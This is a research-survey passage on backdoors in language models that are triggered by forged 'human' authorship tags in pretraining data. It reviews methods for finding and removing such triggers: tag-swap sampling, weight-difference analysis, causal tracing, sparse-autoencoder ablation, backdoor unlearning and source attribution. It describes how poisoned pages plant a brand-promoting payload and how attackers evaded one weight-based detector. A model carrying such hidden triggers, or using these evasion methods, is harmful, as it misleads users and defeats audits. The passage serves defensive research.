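Some forged documents will pass every check on the corpus, and the developer will train on them. Tests on the finished model can still expose a payload if the tester triggers it, but they are much worse at showing which tags were false. Researchers have published several methods for finding or removing unknown triggers, but nobody seems to have tried one on an authorship tag.

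### Changing only the tag

The simplest test keeps the prompt fixed and changes the tag. For a model that may have learned from forged pages about kettles, it works like this:

1. Write an ordinary question, such as "Which kettle should I buy?"
2. Put the "human" tag in front of it and collect several answers, because the model chooses its words partly at random.
3. Do the same with the "machine" tag, and then with no tag.
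4. Count how often each set of answers recommends Brand X.
5. Repeat all this for thousands of other subjects.

If Brand X appears only under the "human" tag, the payload depends on the tag. If it appears in all three sets, the model is responding only to the topic of kettles. The untagged answers also show what a user who doesn't know about the tags will get.

The number of answers needed depends on the payload rate, p. The chance that n answers include the payload at least once is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With 250 forged pages and 50 genuine ones, p is 83% under the mixture formula, so two answers are nearly always enough. With 1,000 genuine pages, p is 20%, and 14 answers are needed for a 95% chance of seeing the payload. With 100,000 genuine pages, about 1,200 are needed. Collecting 14 answers for each of three tag settings on 10,000 subjects means 420,000 answers, which a large developer can easily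 collect.

A payload that only shifts an opinion is harder to find. To distinguish a 60% preference for Brand X from a 50% one, the tester needs about 390 answers per tag (for an 80% chance of success at the usual 5% significance level). Testing 10,000 subjects at that level would also produce about 500 false alarms, so the tester should retest the flagged subjects with fresh answers.

The tag is also supposed to change the output. People may recommend particular brands more often than chatbots do, whatever the product. The tester therefore has to compare the tag's effect on one subject with its usual effect:

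excess = (rate with "human" − rate with "machine") − average of that difference for similar subjects

If the "human" tag raises recommendations of Brand X by 10 percentage points for toasters and irons but by 75 points for kettles, someone should check the kettle pages for forged tags. The gap alone doesn't prove forgery, because people may really like Brand X's kettles, and *Correct Labels Are Not Enough* found that models can depend heavily on labels that are always right.

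### When half of the trigger is unknown

The test works for kettles because kettles are on the list of subjects. If the payload requires both the "human" tag and the word "velquorn", a test without that word produces normal answers under all three tag settings, and the model passes.

Guessing the missing half is rarely practical, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion two-token phrases and 125 trillion three-token ones. The missing half also may not be a phrase. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) lists earlier attacks in which the trigger was a writing style or a sentence structure.

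A developer could narrow the search by replaying real users' prompts with each tag. This would probably find any trigger that many people type by accident, though not one that only the attacker knows.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for the trigger without running the suspect model. The method applies to a model that someone has fine-tuned from a trusted base model. It subtracts a trusted model's weights from the suspect's, then measures how strongly the difference, ΔW, acts on each token in the vocabulary:

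strength = average of ‖ΔW · x‖ over the weight matrices examined

where x is the token's internal representation in the base model. Every fine-tune of the same base tends to affect the same tokens, so the raw ranking is almost useless. Khilar therefore fine-tunes a few clean models and calculates how far each token's strength lies above its normal level among them, in standard deviations. In one case, the trigger was "Quartz ledger:" and the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens.

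The method identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors that count towards the main result. It failed against two kinds of attacker, but both controlled the training, which someone who only publishes web pages can't do. One kept the early layers out of the poisoned training and then filled them with harmless-looking changes, which reduced the method's success to 0 of 16. The other added Khilar's measure to the training loss as a penalty, which reduced it to 0 of 2 while the payload still worked every time.

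The method's assumptions are a bigger obstacle. Forged pages enter during pretraining, so the developer may have no clean base model to subtract. The comparison models would also have to learn the same authorship tags, or the tags would stand out in every tagged model, poisoned or not. Khilar adds that the method works least well on common tokens, and "human" would be among the most common. The largest model tested had 0.5 billion parameters. A different detector that uses only weights separated clean and poisoned models perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters, but its AUROC fell to 0.65 at 7 billion.

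Another option is to run the suspect model. Khilar cites a method that tries 510 text-generation settings and detected 36 of 41 backdoored models with no false alarms.

### Following a trigger through the model

Testers who can't guess a trigger might still recognise its effect inside the model. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) traced a trigger planted in pretraining, three Latin words that make the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model switch from English to French. They ran the model on a prompt with the trigger and again with the trigger corrupted. They copied one internal state at a time from the first run into the second and measured how much of the preference for French each copy restored.

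In layers 3 to 7 of 32, attention heads, which move information between tokens, combined the trigger's three words at the last token's position. The resulting signal stayed at that position through the middle layers, and the final layer converted most of it into a preference for French words.

Through much of the middle and late part of the network, a classifier that reads language from the model's internal state classified the text as English. The signal was still present, because corrupting the state at that one position removed about 95% of the trigger's effect in each layer tested with the gentler form of corruption. The corruption also sometimes made the model produce nonsense.

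Kulumba and colleagues conclude that the signal lies in a separate subspace from ordinary French, but they report a weakness in that interpretation. In layers 16 to 29, where the signal is best hidden, the model has no stable direction for natural French either. The finding that the classifier misses the signal is better supported than this geometric explanation.

The trigger shares components with ordinary language processing. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, compared the ten attention heads most involved in processing the trigger with the ten most involved in ordinary language processing. They measured an overlap of 0.18 to 0.43, or three to six shared heads. An auditor who disabled the trigger's heads would therefore risk damaging the model's normal French.

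The search is slightly easier because a tester who had the right words would not need the right order. The trigger worked at least 96% of the time in five of the six possible word orders, and 70% of the time with the words fully reversed.

*LLM Forensics* looks for smaller parts that an auditor could switch off. It uses sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a model's internal state as a sum of a few features chosen from thousands. Many features identified prompts with the trigger almost perfectly, but most of them didn't control the behaviour. One feature in an attention layer had a perfect F1 score, yet removing the features selected there didn't stop the switch to French at all. The features that did control it were in the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads and adds to. Removing selected features there nearly eliminated the French output, and strengthening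 one of them made the model write French in 89% of tests without any trigger.

The researchers knew the trigger and used it to choose these features. To approximate an audit without that knowledge, they also trained autoencoders on data that never contained the trigger. These autoencoders learned features for switching language, and removing some of them cut the German response from 92% to 39%. But they conclude that tracing how the trigger leads to the behaviour still requires examples that contain the trigger. An auditor looking for a composite trigger would have the tag but not the rest of the trigger.

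### Training away a trigger nobody has found

In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) tested whether removing a known backdoor also removes unknown ones. They gave models up to eight backdoors, each with its own trigger of three rare words. Each trigger made the model switch to French or German, adopt a positive or negative tone, write in all capitals or all lower case, or output one of two fixed sentences, such as "MY NAME IS BOB".

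To remove one backdoor, they inserted its trigger into ordinary text and left the original continuation in place, so that the model learned to ignore the trigger. This took 20 training steps and, judging by their settings, about 200 examples with the trigger. In Llama 3.1, removing the German backdoor or either letter-case backdoor also suppressed the French one. The same amount of training on clean text had no such effect.

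The fixed sentences mostly survived when the researchers removed other backdoors. Removing "MY NAME IS BOB" also left the French backdoor nearly intact. Removing one backdoor weakened another most when the two removals changed the model's internal activity in similar ways, but a developer can't make that comparison for a backdoor nobody has found.

The result also held for triggers planted in pretraining. In the larger Gaperon model, removing either language backdoor removed the other. Bouger and colleagues therefore suggest that developers plant harmless backdoors and later train them away, in the hope of removing an attacker's too. They warn that all their triggers had the same form, so the models may have learned only to ignore any three odd words in the middle of a text.

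| Study | Models | Trigger | Result | What the tester must have |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khilar | SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium | Two-word prefix, planted in fine-tuning | Part of the trigger named in 14 of 14 models | The clean base model and about five clean fine-tunes |
| *LLM Forensics* | Gaperon, 1 and 8 billion parameters | Three Latin words, planted in pretraining | In the 8B model, French cut from 82% to 3% and German from 92% to 0% | Prompts with the trigger |
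| Bouger and colleagues | Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon, 1 to 8 billion parameters | Three rare words, planted in pretraining or continued pretraining | Several other backdoors suppressed, but fixed sentences mostly survived | One known trigger, probably of a similar form |

Only Khilar's method needs clean reference models. Applying the unlearning method directly to an authorship tag would teach the model to ignore the tag, which would defeat the tag's purpose. The developer would instead have to plant a harmless composite trigger, perhaps one that makes the model write in capitals when the "human" tag occurs with the subject of umbrellas. The developer could then train the trigger away using genuine human pages about umbrellas. It is unknown whether this would also weaken an attacker's trigger, such as one about kettles, and the developer could not measure the effect directly without finding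 that trigger.

### Asking the model where it learned something

If a test does reveal a payload, the developer will want to know which documents caused it. Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DEBUGLM*, train a model to name the dataset behind its answer. Each training example appears in two forms, an ordinary one and one that starts with a special debug token and ends with a tag for the dataset. The total loss is

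loss = loss(answer | prompt) + β · loss(answer, source tag | debug token, prompt)

where β sets how much weight the second form gets. The debug token is in effect a deliberate backdoor trigger whose payload is the source tag.

Across five datasets, two 8-billion-parameter models named the right source about 96% of the time. A separate small classifier that read the finished answers did slightly better, at about 98%. But when the model had to answer with a single letter, methods that compare the answer's text with the training data failed badly, while DebugLM still had a high success rate. DebugLM also beat the comparison methods when the researchers replaced one dataset's tag with 199 separate author tags.

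False labels would very probably mislead a DebugLM-style model. The loss rewards the model for reproducing whatever source tag the developer assigned, regardless of who wrote the text. If every page that recommends Brand X had a forged "human" tag, the model would confidently report "human" as the source of the recommendation. This is an inference, because the main experiments all used correct labels. Mo and colleagues warn of a different problem, "tag spoofing", in which someone fine-tunes a model to report false sources.

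Tags for websites would be more useful to an investigator, because a site tag is true even when the page is a forgery. The model could identify the sites behind the Brand X recommendation, and the developer could then examine their pages. The same system can also learn to refuse questions that draw on a named source. In tests, it refused almost everything from the chosen dataset and almost nothing from the others. A developer could block one suspicious site this way until the next training run. But Mo and colleagues don't know whether the method would work with millions of overlapping sources, and a web crawl contains at least that many.

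### Does the model notice a false tag?

A model that can tell machine writing from human writing might detect a false "human" tag. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) studied whether models encode the difference between the two and whether they use it. He tested six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, along with versions further trained as assistants. The test texts, none of which had authorship tags, were German chat messages, newspaper segments and textbook summaries, together with machine-written counterparts of each.

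Simple classifiers applied to the models' internal activations separated human from machine text well. But when asked who had written a text, the models often rated human texts as more machine-like than machine texts. A bias toward answering "human" can't explain this, because it would shift the scores of both kinds of text equally. Later training made the answers worse on average, by about as much as a drop in AUROC from 0.50 to 0.41.

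Some commercial models also did poorly in a pilot test on the chat messages. GPT-5.4 classified at most 7% of its own messages as machine-written, and Claude Opus 4.6 at most 14%. These results may not hold for the newest models or for longer texts, since Gemini 4 Carbon did far better in the tests by Desai and colleagues.

Laubrock also fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations plus about 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of who wrote a news text. The model's answers improved on the newspaper segments and textbook summaries but became inverted on the chat messages. Across the study, a few labelled examples moved the answers toward their labels and hardly changed what the classifiers could detect from the text itself. False labels might therefore teach a model to give wrong answers about authorship while it still encodes the difference.

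Encoding the difference could help or hurt a tagged model. The text might then outweigh a false tag, but the model might also learn the forged pages as a separate group, as the mixture formula assumes.

A developer could try to use the encoded difference to find machine-written documents tagged "human", by training a classifier on the model's activations for documents of known authorship and running it on everything with that tag. This classifier may add little to an ordinary detector, because classifiers that only counted words and short phrases also separated Laubrock's human and machine texts well. To test whether a forged tag changes what the model encodes, researchers would have to show a model trained on tagged data the same machine-written page under both tags and compare the classifier's outputs.
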